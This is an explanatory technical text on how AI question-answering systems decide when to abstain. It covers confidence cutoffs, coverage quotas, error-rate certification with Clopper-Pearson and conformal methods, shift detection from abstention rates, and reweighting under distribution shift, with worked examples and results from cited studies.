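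A model can misrank answers because it is more overconfident about unfamiliar questions than familiar ones. Kamath, Jia and Liang published an early study of this problem, *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020). They trained BERT, a language model of that period, on SQuAD, a dataset in which each question comes with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. They then tested it on mixtures of 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 from one of five other datasets, which covered material such as news articles and trivia. BERT answered about 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, but between 18% and 48% on the other datasets.

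The model's confidence was the probability it gave to its chosen answer. Among answers with a confidence of 0.6, about 80% were right if the question came from SQuAD and about 45% if it came from elsewhere. A developer who had tested the model only on SQuAD would think a cutoff of 0.6 was safe. A quota that ranked answers to the mixed questions by confidence would rank these two groups equally.

Kamath and colleagues then trained a separate error predictor that used passage length, answer length and the model's five highest probabilities. Half of its training data came from SQuAD and half from one of the other datasets. They tested it on a mixture containing another of those datasets, which gave 20 combinations of training and test data. The table shows the average share of questions the system could answer at a given accuracy.

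| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Ideal ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Experience with one kind of unfamiliar question therefore helped with another, although all three scores remained far from the ideal ranking. The gains were larger when the two unfamiliar datasets were similar. The researchers took these coverages from the test results, so they assumed the best possible cutoff. The experiment measures how well each score ranks the questions. A developer who had to set the cutoff in advance could do worse.

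Mixing the datasets caused much of the difficulty. When all the test questions came from SQuAD, or all from another dataset, the model's own probability did about as well as the error predictor. If the model is overconfident to a similar degree on every question, the ranking of its answers by probability stays mostly intact, but in a mixture, overconfident answers rank above safer ones.

The ranking of answers by confidence can also get worse as a shift becomes more severe. When Rabanser and Papernot added increasing amounts of corruption to photographs, the accuracy of the answers given fell further below what an ideal ranking would achieve. Abstaining on the least confident answers no longer left mainly easy images.

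### The abstention rate as an alarm

If a developer keeps the cutoff fixed, a change in the abstention rate is evidence that the questions have changed. The developer can measure this rate without labels by counting how many answers pass the cutoff.

The rate is fairly stable when the questions stay the same. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) set cutoffs for a range of target abstention rates on half of a test set, and the actual rates on the other half were within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average. Smaller batches vary more. If an assistant normally answers 80% of questions, the number it answers in a batch of 100 has a standard deviation of 4. A result below 68 or above 92 would rarely happen by chance, so the fall to 40 in case A would be obvious.

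Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a formal test. They begin with a large unlabelled sample of ordinary inputs and choose ten cutoffs that give different levels of coverage, from 10% upwards. For each cutoff, they calculate a lower bound that the true coverage is very unlikely to fall below if nothing has changed. They then look at a window of recent inputs and measure the shortfall:

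V = (1/10) × the sum of max(0, bⱼ − cⱼ) over the ten cutoffs

Here bⱼ is the lower bound for cutoff j, and cⱼ is the share of the window that passes it. If V is significantly above zero, the system raises an alarm.

The tests covered three image classifiers, with shifts that included noise, rotation and images designed to cause mistakes. With windows of only 50 images, the alarm score had an AUROC above 0.9 for all three, meaning that a shifted window scored higher than an ordinary one more than 90% of the time. In one test, which used images from outside the classifier's usual distribution, the bound still held at 90% coverage, and the largest shortfall came at around 40% coverage. A developer who monitored only a high-coverage cutoff could have missed the change.

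An alarm based on coverage doesn't show whether the error rate has changed. In case A, it goes off even though the error rate is still 10%. The warning is still useful, because users are getting half as many answers and reviewers have three times as many cases.

In case B, the alarm does not go off when the developer most needs it. Abstentions fall from 20 to zero, but the method of Bar-Shalom and colleagues does not detect this because it counts only drops in coverage. A developer might even take the fall as a sign that the assistant had improved. A check for changes in either direction would detect the rise in answers, because 100 is five standard deviations above the usual 80.

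Real failures can be harder to detect. In one test, Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from each list. Qwen3-4B withheld 17.2% of its answers on average, compared with 10.9% on ordinary familiar questions. In a batch of 100 questions, that is a rise of only about two standard deviations, even though every answer it gave was wrong.

Some changes in the questions leave the distribution of scores the same. Suppose the 100 questions now include 60 easy ones and 40 hard ones, and the assistant gives half of the hard ones a score of 0.9. There are still 80 answers at 0.9 and 20 at 0.5, so both policies release 80 answers. But 16 of them are now wrong, twice as many as before, and nobody can detect this from the scores alone.

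Saeed and colleagues tested alarms that use more information than the number of answers passing a cutoff. One keeps a running total of how far the error predictor's scores depart from normal. It detected the change in at least 97% of simulated streams, after 13 questions or fewer on average, when all incoming questions came from an unfamiliar subject or when "none of the above" was the only suitable answer listed for half of them. It never detected a change in how often each news topic came up, because the individual questions still looked familiar. A separate check on how often the model predicted each topic caught that change in 95% to 99% of streams. Missing the change would have done little harm here, since accuracy on the news stories held up.

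The response to an alarm also has to be effective. When the system switched to a stricter cutoff after an alarm, Qwen3-4B's error rate on MMLU fell from 16.0% to 12.5%, still above the 10% target.

A quota keeps the abstention rate constant, so the rate can't show that the questions have changed. An auditor checking a log of which questions the assistant answered would see 80% coverage in every case in the first table. The developer can monitor the cutoff instead, because it has to move to keep coverage at 80%. In case A, the lowest confidence among the answers given falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

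In cases B and C, that number stays at 0.9, but the highest confidence among the withheld answers rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A developer should therefore record the scores on both sides of the cutoff, or at several points in the ranking. These records contain the same kind of information as the abstention rate under a fixed cutoff, so they also miss any change that doesn't affect the scores.

The quota keeps sending answers to reviewers in cases B and C, while the fixed cutoff sends none. The share of withheld answers that are wrong falls from 50% originally to 18% in case B and 10% in case C. That fall alone could mean either that the assistant has improved or that its scores are no longer a useful guide to which answers are wrong.

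The developer can tell these apart by labeling a random sample of the answers that users received. In the example where the scores look unchanged, a sample of 100 released answers would contain about 20 errors instead of the usual 10. That is more than three standard deviations above the usual count, so the sample would probably reveal a problem that neither the abstention rate nor the moving cutoff can show.

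## What can a calibration sample guarantee for each policy?

A calibration sample can guarantee that an assistant with a quota answers close to the intended share of questions. If the sample is labelled, it can also guarantee a limit on the error rate under an error-target threshold.

Both guarantees assume that past and future questions are exchangeable, which means that every order of arrival is equally likely. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) describe this as a generalisation of the more familiar assumption that questions are drawn independently from one distribution. A sample of questions that users complained about is not exchangeable with ordinary traffic, even if both come from the same week.

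If scores are exchangeable and there are no ties, the next question's score is equally likely to take any rank among the scores so far. For example, after an assistant has scored 99 questions, the next one has a 1 in 100 chance of getting the highest score. Some of the calculations below use binomial probabilities, which require independent draws.

### Setting a quota from unlabelled questions

When a developer sets an 80% quota at the 20th percentile of past scores, as described earlier, the true coverage will differ a little from 80% because the sample is finite. With 500 questions, the standard error is

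√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points, so about 95% of samples give a true coverage between 76.5% and 83.5%. Halving the error takes four times as many questions, but this costs little because nobody has to label them.

Geifman and El-Yaniv give a more cautious formula that holds at any level of coverage. With probability 1 − δ, coverage is within ε of the target, where n is the number of questions and

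ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

For 500 questions and 95% confidence, ε is 6.1 percentage points.

The calibration sample has to be separate from the model's training data, because a model tends to be more confident about examples it has already seen. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Geifman and El-Yaniv set cutoffs on an image classifier's training images, and coverage fell short of all six targets from 70% to 95%, by an average of 11.98 percentage points.

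Geifman and El-Yaniv also tested SelectiveNet, a network that learns both to classify and to abstain. Its training penalizes coverage below the target, and after training it answers whenever its selection score is above 0.5. Without adjustment on held-out data, it missed the targets by an average of 3.63 percentage points. It answered too often when the target was low and too rarely when it was high, with 77.34% coverage for a target of 70% and 90.99% for a target of 95%. They therefore recommend resetting the cutoff at a percentile of held-out scores, even for a network trained to meet a quota.

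*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the general practice. The study compared 18 methods on 44 datasets of images and tables, checking how accurate each method's answers were and whether it kept to its coverage target. There was no clear winner, and most of the methods did not differ significantly. A developer who only wants reliable coverage therefore has little reason to choose a complicated training method over a threshold set at a percentile of ordinary confidence scores.

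### Certifying one cutoff with labels

A developer can use unlabelled questions to count how many answers pass a cutoff, but needs labels to count how many of those answers are wrong. Suppose the developer fixes a cutoff in advance and wants to show that its selective risk is below 10%. In a labelled sample, 12 of the 200 answers that pass the cutoff are wrong, an observed error rate of 6%.

The true rate could still be higher, because the sample might contain unusually few errors by chance. If the true rate were 10%, the developer would expect 20 errors, and the chance of seeing 12 or fewer would be 3.2%. This is less than 5%, so the developer can certify the cutoff with 95% confidence. With 13 errors, the chance would be 5.7% and the cutoff would fail.

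This test uses the Clopper-Pearson bound. If w of m answers are wrong, the upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that solves

P(at most w errors in m answers, if the error rate is p) = δ

where δ is the chance of failure that the developer accepts. For 12 errors in 200 answers and a δ of 5%, the bound is about 9.5%. The next table shows how many errors a sample may contain if the developer wants to certify a 10% target with 95% confidence.

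| Answers that pass the cutoff | Most errors allowed | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 0% |
| 50 | 1 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 4 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 12 | 6.0% |
| 500 | 38 | 7.6% |

With fewer than 29 answers, even a perfect record isn't enough. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) includes a test that allowed a model to accept at most 15% of unanswerable questions. A single mistake in 28 put the upper bound on that rate at 16%, so every policy for that model failed.

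Simpler bounds need even more data. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) compares Clopper-Pearson with a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2m) to the observed error rate. For m = 200 answers, this adds 8.7 percentage points, so the developer could certify a 10% target with at most two errors, while Clopper-Pearson allows up to 12.

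A developer with a quota can use the same test. After setting the quota's cutoff from unlabelled questions, the developer can label a fresh sample of the answers that pass it and compute an upper bound on the quota's selective risk. The bound is valid even if it is higher than the developer would like.

### Searching through many cutoffs

The developer usually has to test many cutoffs to find an error-target threshold, and each additional test increases the chance that a cutoff will pass by luck. Suppose the developer tests 20 cutoffs whose true error rates are all slightly above 10%, and each has up to a 5% chance of passing. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 64%. The real chance is lower because the cutoffs share most of their answers, but it can still be well above 5%.

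One correction is to divide the permitted chance of failure by the number of cutoffs. Dong and Shinnou prove that this works for any list of cutoffs chosen before looking at the labels. With 20 cutoffs, each test gets a δ of 0.25%, and the maximum number of errors allowed in 200 answers falls from 12 to 8. An implementation should follow the theorem rather than the printed algorithm, which leaves out the division and takes its candidate cutoffs from the calibration scores.

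Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 procedure uses binary search to reduce the number of tests. It tests a cutoff in the middle of the ranked sample, moves to a looser cutoff if the test passes or a stricter one if it fails, and repeats. A sample of 500 questions takes nine steps, and each step gets a ninth of the permitted chance of failure.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that the binary search may end at a cutoff that doesn't meet the target. The search relies on the error rate falling whenever the cutoff gets stricter, but sometimes it rises. If one of ten answers is wrong and a stricter cutoff withholds a right one, the error rate rises from 10% to 11.1%.

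Learn then Test, a 2021 framework by Angelopoulos and colleagues, tests a separate hypothesis for each cutoff, that its error rate is too high. The developer may use a cutoff only after rejecting its hypothesis. Any method that limits the chance of even one false rejection to δ works, such as dividing δ among the tests.

Testing the cutoffs in a fixed order can avoid dividing δ among them. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, starts with the strictest cutoff, uses the full δ for every test, and stops at the first failure. The search can return an unsafe cutoff only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ. However, one unlucky failure ends the search. The strictest cutoffs also let through the fewest answers, so the sequence has to start at a cutoff with enough answers to pass, and Kotte requires at least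 20.

A developer with plenty of labelled questions can instead split them in two. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* uses one part to choose the cutoffs, then certifies those fixed cutoffs on the other. The developer can search for cutoffs as thoroughly as they like, because the labels used for certification don't influence the search.

### Conformal prediction and its limits

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into sets of possible answers with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one. It uses exchangeability directly, so it works for any model and scoring method.

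A developer has a model that assigns a probability to each option in a multiple-choice question, and wants sets of options that contain the right answer 90% of the time. For each of 99 past questions, the developer records one minus the probability that the model gave to the right option, so a high number means the model did badly. The developer then takes the 90th smallest of these numbers. If that number is 0.85, the set for a new question includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15.

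This works because the new question's number is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks among the past ones. The chance that it is no higher than the 90th smallest past number is therefore at least 90 in 100, and whenever this happens, the set contains the right option. Researchers call this chance "coverage", but we call it "set coverage" here to distinguish it from the share of questions the assistant answers.

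A set can contain several options, so an assistant that must give one answer still needs a rule for when to answer. It might answer only when the set has exactly one option, but 90% coverage across all sets does not guarantee that 90% of those answers will be right. Suppose 40 of 100 questions have single-option sets. Coverage of 90% allows 10 of the 100 sets to omit the correct answer, and if all 10 are single-option sets, 25% of the assistant's answers will be wrong.

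Open-ended questions have no limit on the number of possible answers, and Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) note in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* that the resulting prediction sets often carry little information.

### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues adapted these ideas to an assistant that gives one answer or none. They count a loss of 1 when the assistant gives a wrong answer and 0 when it gives a right answer or abstains. With n labelled questions and a target α, their rule chooses the loosest cutoff that satisfies

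(wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 in the numerator allows for a possible wrong answer to the next question. With 500 questions and a target of 5%, the cutoff may let through at most 24 wrong answers.

The rule needs no correction for trying many cutoffs, because a stricter cutoff can only remove wrong answers from the count. Selective risk lacks this property because its denominator, the number of answers given, also changes with the cutoff.

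The rule therefore limits the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer. Dividing this share by coverage gives selective risk. If 5% of all questions receive a wrong answer and the assistant answers half of all questions, 10% of its answers are wrong. If it answers one question in five, 25% of its answers are wrong. An assistant that answered 5% of questions and got every one wrong would still meet the target.

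An error rate can be measured over all questions or only over those answered. A quota keeps coverage close to a known level, so a developer can easily convert one rate into the other. Coverage varies under a threshold, so a user who hears that the error rate is "5%" needs to know which rate it is.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration samples. If half of all samples led to a true rate of 2% and the other half to 8%, the average would be 5%, but a developer with one of the worse samples would be well above the target. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also describe versions that limit the chance of this. With 500 questions and 95% confidence, an exact binomial bound allows 16 wrong answers instead of 24.

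The method was tested with Google's Gemini Pro on two question sets, TriviaQA and Temporal Sequences. The confidence score was based on how well the model's answer agreed with ten further answers sampled from it, and calibration kept the rate of wrong answers within its target. A simpler rule, which chose the cutoff where the rate of wrong answers in the calibration sample just met the target, could exceed the target when that sample was small.

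This kind of guarantee depends on accurate labels. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues labelled answers automatically by comparing them with reference answers, then checked 100 from each set by hand. They concluded that the measured error rate could be too low by about one percentage point on TriviaQA and by up to five points on Temporal Sequences, where answers can be long. A measured rate of 5% on Temporal Sequences could therefore mean a true rate of 10%.

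Lee and colleagues count an answer as right if it implies the reference answer, because requiring an exact match counts many correct answers as wrong and makes the assistant abstain too often. To reduce labeling costs, they have people label some of the answers and a second model label the rest, and they use conformal prediction to limit how often the second model's labels are wrong. The guarantee covers the error rate among the answers given and holds with high probability.

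### Limiting errors among the answers given

Conformal selection limits the share of errors among the answers chosen from a batch. For each new answer, the developer counts the wrong answers in the calibration sample that scored at least as high, adds one, and divides by the sample size plus one. If three wrong answers in a sample of 500 scored that high, the result is 4/501, or about 0.008. A small result is evidence that the new answer is right.

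The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses at once, then determines how many answers to release. With a batch of 100 and an error target of 10%, it finds the largest k for which the kth smallest value is at most 0.001k, and it releases the k answers with the smallest values. Releasing 60 answers, for example, requires the 60th smallest value to be at most 0.06. The cutoff therefore depends on the whole batch, as it does for a quota that ranks a batch of questions, but the number of answers released can vary. The guarantee holds on average over calibration samples and batches, with a batch that releases no answers counted as having no errors.

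Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) criticise a version of this method called conformal alignment for being slow and for withholding many correct answers. Their method, *COIN*, instead sets one cutoff in advance. It computes a Clopper-Pearson bound on selective risk at successive cutoffs and keeps the loosest cutoff whose bound is within the target. In tests on text and image questions, COIN kept more correct answers than conformal alignment while staying within the target. Each Clopper-Pearson bound covers the error rate at only one cutoff, so a developer who compares many cutoffs needs one of the corrections described above.

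Dong and Shinnou's method gives the same type of guarantee. They state it for exchangeable questions, but their proof assumes independent draws. If a day's questions tended to be all easy or all hard, they could be exchangeable without being independent, and the binomial calculation would understate the uncertainty.

An assistant must abstain more often to keep selective risk within a target with high probability than to keep it there on average. Several recent methods therefore aim only for the average, starting from a rule called Linear Expectation Constraints, or LEC. With a target of 10%, each wrong answer adds 0.9 to a running total and each right answer subtracts 0.1, so nine right answers offset one wrong one. If the expected total is zero or less, selective risk is within the target. LEC chooses the loosest cutoff at which the total on the calibration sample is low enough.

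The total can rise or fall as the cutoff loosens, so the loosest cutoff that qualifies may do so by luck. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs an exact example in which LEC exceeds its target even though the questions are drawn independently from the same distribution.

The method starts from a cutoff already known to be safe and loosens it by a limited amount. Suppose the target error rate is 10% and the starting cutoff answers half of all questions with an error rate of 6%. With 1,000 calibration questions, one version of the rule limits the search to the next 20 answers in the ranking. Adding all of them would raise coverage by about two percentage points. In tests, the method produced useful gains on three question sets, but it was conservative when the starting cutoff's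 error rate was already close to the target.

*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) takes a less strict approach. It accepts a cutoff only if every stricter one also meets the constraint, which excludes isolated lucky results, and it adds a small safety margin. Its guarantee is asymptotic. Selective risk approaches the target or falls below it as the calibration sample grows, but this isn't guaranteed at any particular sample size.

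In a test with an error target of 15%, two open models answered 46.2% of the questions in CoQA, a set of conversational questions, with an average error rate of 14.3%. On MedMCQA, which contains medical exam questions, they answered 58.7% with an error rate of 13.8%. A method based on Hoeffding's inequality answered 6.1 percentage points fewer on CoQA and 7.4 fewer on MedMCQA. That comparison favours the new method, because Hoeffding's inequality is much looser than Clopper-Pearson for small samples.

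| Method | Error rate it limits | When the limit holds |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal abstention | Wrong answers among all questions | On average, or with high probability in some versions |
| Conformal selection | Wrong answers among those released from a batch | On average |
| Lee and colleagues | Wrong answers among those given | With high probability |
| COIN | Wrong answers among those given | With high probability |
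| Dong and Shinnou | Wrong answers among those given | With high probability |
| Kotte | Wrong answers among those given | With high probability |
| Wang, Ye and colleagues | Wrong answers among those given | On average, given a safe starting cutoff |
| Lin and Dong | Wrong answers among those given | On average, as the sample grows |

None of these guarantees applies to an individual answer or to each type of question separately. An assistant could meet a 10% target overall while getting 5% of its history answers and 30% of its law answers wrong, if it answered four times as many history questions as law questions.

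### Meeting a target by answering almost nothing

An assistant can meet any of these error targets by abstaining on nearly every question. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that always abstaining has zero loss, and Dong and Shinnou's procedure reports that the target is unattainable if no cutoff qualifies. An assistant certified only to have an error rate below 10% could therefore answer 80% of questions or 1%.

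Kotte calculates how much abstention a target makes unavoidable. If a share μ of all the proposed answers would be wrong and the target is α, the assistant has to withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of its answers. The formula assumes an ideal ranking in which every withheld answer is wrong. For the ten-question example, where the expected error rate without abstention is 24.5%, a 10% target requires withholding at least 16.1%. The actual scores ranked the answers less well, so the assistant had to withhold 40%.

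A developer can use the same formula to check whether a quota is compatible with an error target. An 80% quota lets the assistant withhold 20% of its answers, which is enough to meet a 10% error target only if at most 28% of the proposed answers are wrong. Above 28%, the assistant cannot meet both the quota and the target, even with a better confidence score or more calibration data.

In Kotte's experiments, six open models were wrong so often that meeting strict error targets would have required withholding a large share of answers. On the factual questions in NQ Open, the average error rate was 80.4%, so a 10% target would have required withholding at least 78.2% of answers. Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, a Hoeffding bound could certify a cutoff in only 51 cases, and the most successful bound could do so in 80. If the score gives no information about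 which answers are right and the model's error rate is above the target, the only valid policy is to abstain on everything.

### Certifying error and coverage together

In the procedure from *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026), the developer sets a maximum selective risk and a minimum coverage. With probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure either returns a cutoff that satisfies both limits or reports that it found none. The minimum coverage prevents an assistant from meeting the guarantee by answering almost nothing.

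The developer first uses separate data to train the model and choose a list of candidate settings. For each candidate, the procedure then uses a fresh labelled sample to compute an upper bound on risk and a lower bound on coverage. It discards every candidate whose risk bound is too high or whose coverage bound is too low. From the rest, it chooses the one with the best guaranteed value after subtracting a penalty for each abstention.

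The sample has to be larger when the minimum coverage is low, because fewer of the questions produce answers to check. For K candidates and a minimum coverage of c, the number of labelled questions must be at least

32 ln(32K/δ) / c

With 20 candidates and 95% confidence, this requires 379 questions for a minimum coverage of 80% and 3,027 for a minimum of 10%. Passing the risk test can require more. Suppose an assistant answers 80% of the labelled questions and gets 5% of those answers wrong. With 2,000 questions, the procedure can certify that selective risk is below 10% and coverage is above 75%, but with 1,000 questions, the risk test fails.

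Yu and Liu tested the method on images, and the results depended heavily on the model and the task. On ImageNet, a large image classification benchmark, they set a maximum risk of 5% and a minimum coverage of 1%, and used 33,000 images for certification. The highest coverage they could certify was 27.5% for the weakest of three classifiers and 82.9% for the strongest. These classifiers could return several labels for one image, so the figures don't show what to expect from an assistant that gives a single answer. When the task was to label every part of a photograph, with a maximum risk of 10%, the median certified coverage was 22.1%.

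In a stress test on synthetic data, the procedure issued a certificate in 150 of 480 runs, and none of the certified settings broke its limits on new data. In the other 330 runs, it reported that no candidate qualified.

The method can handle partial errors, such as the share of a photograph that a model labels wrongly, but this makes it more cautious than necessary when every answer is either right or wrong. In that case, a developer can combine two Clopper-Pearson bounds for each cutoff, one on selective risk and one on coverage, and divide the permitted chance of failure among all the bounds. This simpler method certifies both limits in the example with 1,000 questions, where Yu and Liu's risk test fails. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* combines two limits on risk in a similar way.

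## Which guarantees survive a change in the questions?

A developer can maintain the coverage that a quota guarantees however the questions change, by tracking how often the assistant answers and adjusting the cutoff. A limit on errors is harder to maintain, because the developer must either know enough about how the questions have changed or keep finding out which of the new answers are wrong.

### Reweighting past questions

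The guarantees that rest on exchangeability lapse when new questions differ from the calibration sample. If the developer knows how the mix has changed, the old labels are still useful. Past questions of a kind that has become more common simply have to count for more:

w(x) = how common question x is in new traffic / how common it was in the past

In the harder version of the earlier 100-question example, easy questions fell from 80% of the traffic to 40% and hard ones rose from 20% to 60%. Each easy past question therefore gets a weight of 0.5 and each hard one a weight of 3. If the assistant answered everything, the old sample would contain 8 easy errors and 10 hard ones, an error rate of 18%. Weighting those errors gives 8 × 0.5 + 10 × 3 = 34 per 100 questions, or 34%, the true error rate on the new mix.

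Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, used these weights to repair conformal prediction sets. With 99 past questions, ordinary conformal prediction gives each of them, and the new question, an equal share of 1%. The weighted version gives past question i a share of

w(xᵢ) / (total weight of the past questions + weight of the new question)

The developer ranks the past questions by how badly the model did on them, as before, and adds up their shares until the total reaches 90%. If the sample has 80 easy questions and 19 hard ones, and the new question is hard, each easy question has a share of 0.5% and each hard one a share of 3%. Set coverage on the new traffic is then at least 90% on average.

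Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. Ordinary conformal intervals with a 90% target contained the true value 90.2% of the time when nothing had changed. This fell to 82.2% after the researchers altered the mix of test cases, and weighting brought it back to 90.8%.

Weighting makes the sample less informative, because a few questions carry much of the total. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

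(sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

For the 100 past questions above, this is 100² / 200, or 50, so the developer's 100 labelled questions give only as much precision as 50 would.

The method assumes that the chance of a right answer to any given question stays the same and only the frequency of the questions changes. Statisticians call this covariate shift, a stricter use of the term than the one given earlier. The assumption fails if the facts change, such as who holds an office, or if the developer updates the model. Weighting also can't help with a kind of question missing from the past sample, since there are no examples to weight. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the same strategy to label shift, where some answers become more common but the questions that go with each answer stay the same.

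### Estimating the weights

Developers rarely know the weights, but they can estimate them without labelling any new answers. They train a classifier to tell new questions from past ones. If the classifier gives a question a probability p of being new, the weight is proportional to p / (1 − p). On the wing data, weights estimated this way gave 91.0% set coverage.

That test had only five input variables, but one of the two classifiers still sometimes gave a case a 100% probability of being new. This implies an infinite weight, so the researchers kept its probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. Errors in the weights also make the guarantee inaccurate. If the developer in the example estimated that hard questions made up 40% of new traffic when the true share was 60%, the weighted error rate would be 26% instead of 34%.

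Large weights weaken the guarantee even when they are correct. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a case where a few inputs have a weight of about 21 and the rest have a weight of about 0.99. Any bound that scales with the largest weight is then as loose as if the calibration sample were 21 times smaller. The paper caps large weights at a level justified by the data and extends its guarantee to estimated weights.

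Text is much harder to compare than a set of five measurements. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) consider it infeasible to estimate weights from raw prompts, so they first turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings. They then train the classifier on these embeddings.

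After a large shift, a new prompt can still have a far greater weight than any past prompt. The conformal set then has to include every possible answer, which makes it valid but useless. Lin and colleagues replace the new prompt's weight with the largest weight in the calibration sample and prove separate bounds on set coverage for this method. On MMLU, this method kept set coverage closer to its target than ordinary conformal prediction did, especially when the subjects differed a lot.

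Using embeddings also strengthens the central assumption, because correctness now has to stay the same among prompts with the same embedding. Questions about a famous football final and an obscure one may have very similar embeddings, so a shift towards obscure matches could lower accuracy without changing the weights much. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) makes the related objection that similarity between prompts is often a shallow guide to what makes a model reliable.

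One paper improves the confidence score instead of the weights. Its score measures how much seeing the question reduces the model's uncertainty about its answer at each layer of the network. When calibrated on one academic subject and tested on another, this score balanced set size and coverage better than scores based only on the model's output. The paper doesn't claim that the score restores the formal guarantee.

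### Separate cutoffs for known kinds of question

A developer who has labels for several kinds of question can certify a cutoff for each kind instead of estimating weights. Saeed and colleagues' SHIFT-JEV system does this. It compares the model's internal representation of each new input with stored examples and assigns the input to the nearest known kind. If nothing is close enough, it uses the stricter of two cutoffs, one certified on familiar questions and the other on two practice datasets that stand in for a shift.

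For a known kind of question, the error rate stays within its target with 90% probability if the new questions of that kind are exchangeable with the labelled ones. Saeed and colleagues state that no such guarantee is possible for an unseen shift, so they counted failures. The table shows how many of each model's 27 tests had an error rate above a 10% target, with average coverage in brackets.

| Rule | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B |
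|---|---|---|
| Answer when a conformal set has one option | 14 (53.6%) | 9 (73.8%) |
| Cutoff certified on familiar questions | 4 (33.3%) | 6 (60.4%) |
| SHIFT-JEV's choice of cutoff for each input | 4 (33.3%) | 6 (60.1%) |
| Stricter of the two cutoffs for every input | 3 (32.8%) | 2 (52.7%) |

The conformal sets did badly because they control set coverage, not the error rate. Choosing a cutoff for each input made almost no difference. Using the stricter cutoff everywhere did best, although Saeed and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results and say it needs confirming.

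With a 5% target, SHIFT-JEV never exceeded the limit, but only because it answered 0.0% of the changed questions with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger one. The calibration samples were too small to certify an error rate that low.

### Moving a quota's cutoff after each question

A developer can also adjust the cutoff as questions arrive, without knowing how they have changed. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced this approach for prediction sets. The method makes later sets larger whenever a set misses the right answer, and slightly smaller whenever a set contains it. In a test on swings in stock prices, sets that didn't adjust fell far short of their 90% target for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adjusted sets stayed close to it.

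Gibbs and Candès adjust the target level from which the method computes its cutoff. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) adjusts the cutoff directly, and the same rule can run a quota. After each question, the developer sets

new cutoff = old cutoff + step × (answered − target)

where "answered" is 1 if the assistant answered and 0 if it abstained. With an 80% quota and a step of 0.05, each answer raises the cutoff by 0.01 and each abstention lowers it by 0.04. The two balance when the assistant gives four answers for every abstention.

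The guarantee comes from adding up these changes over T questions. Every cutoff between the first and the last cancels, which mathematicians call telescoping, and leaves

last cutoff − first cutoff = step × (number answered − target × T)

Dividing both sides by step × T gives

coverage − target = (last cutoff − first cutoff) / (step × T)

The cutoff can't travel far if every score lies between 0 and 1. Once it is above 1, no score reaches it, so the assistant abstains and the cutoff falls. Once it is at or below 0, every score passes, so the assistant answers and the cutoff rises. It can therefore overshoot either end by no more than part of one step, and its whole range is at most 1 + step. Coverage misses its target by at most

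(1 + step) / (step × T)

For a step of 0.05 and 1,000 questions, the bound is 1.05 / 50, or 2.1 percentage points. It holds for any sequence of questions, including one chosen to defeat it. It also holds for any 1,000 questions in a row, so an assistant with an 80% quota always withholds between 179 and 221 answers. Over 100 questions, the bound is 21 points, and coverage could fall to 59%.

The step determines how quickly the bound tightens and how much the cutoff jumps around.

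| Step | Largest miss over 1,000 questions | Largest miss over 10,000 questions | Fall in cutoff after an abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 20.1 points | 2.0 points | 0.004 |
| 0.05 | 2.1 points | 0.2 points | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 points | 0.03 points | 0.4 |

With a step of 0.5, a single abstention can lower the cutoff from 0.9 to 0.5. Whether the assistant answers a question then depends much more on what happened with the previous one than on how confident the assistant is.

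Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, work out the loss this instability causes for prediction sets, and their reasoning carries over to quotas. Even with a perfectly placed cutoff, the assistant doesn't answer exactly 80% of questions, because the number of high scores varies by chance. Over a million questions, the number of answers has a standard deviation of 400. A step of 0.05 keeps the number within 21 of its target, so the assistant has to withhold some answers that the ideal cutoff would release, and release some that it would withhold.

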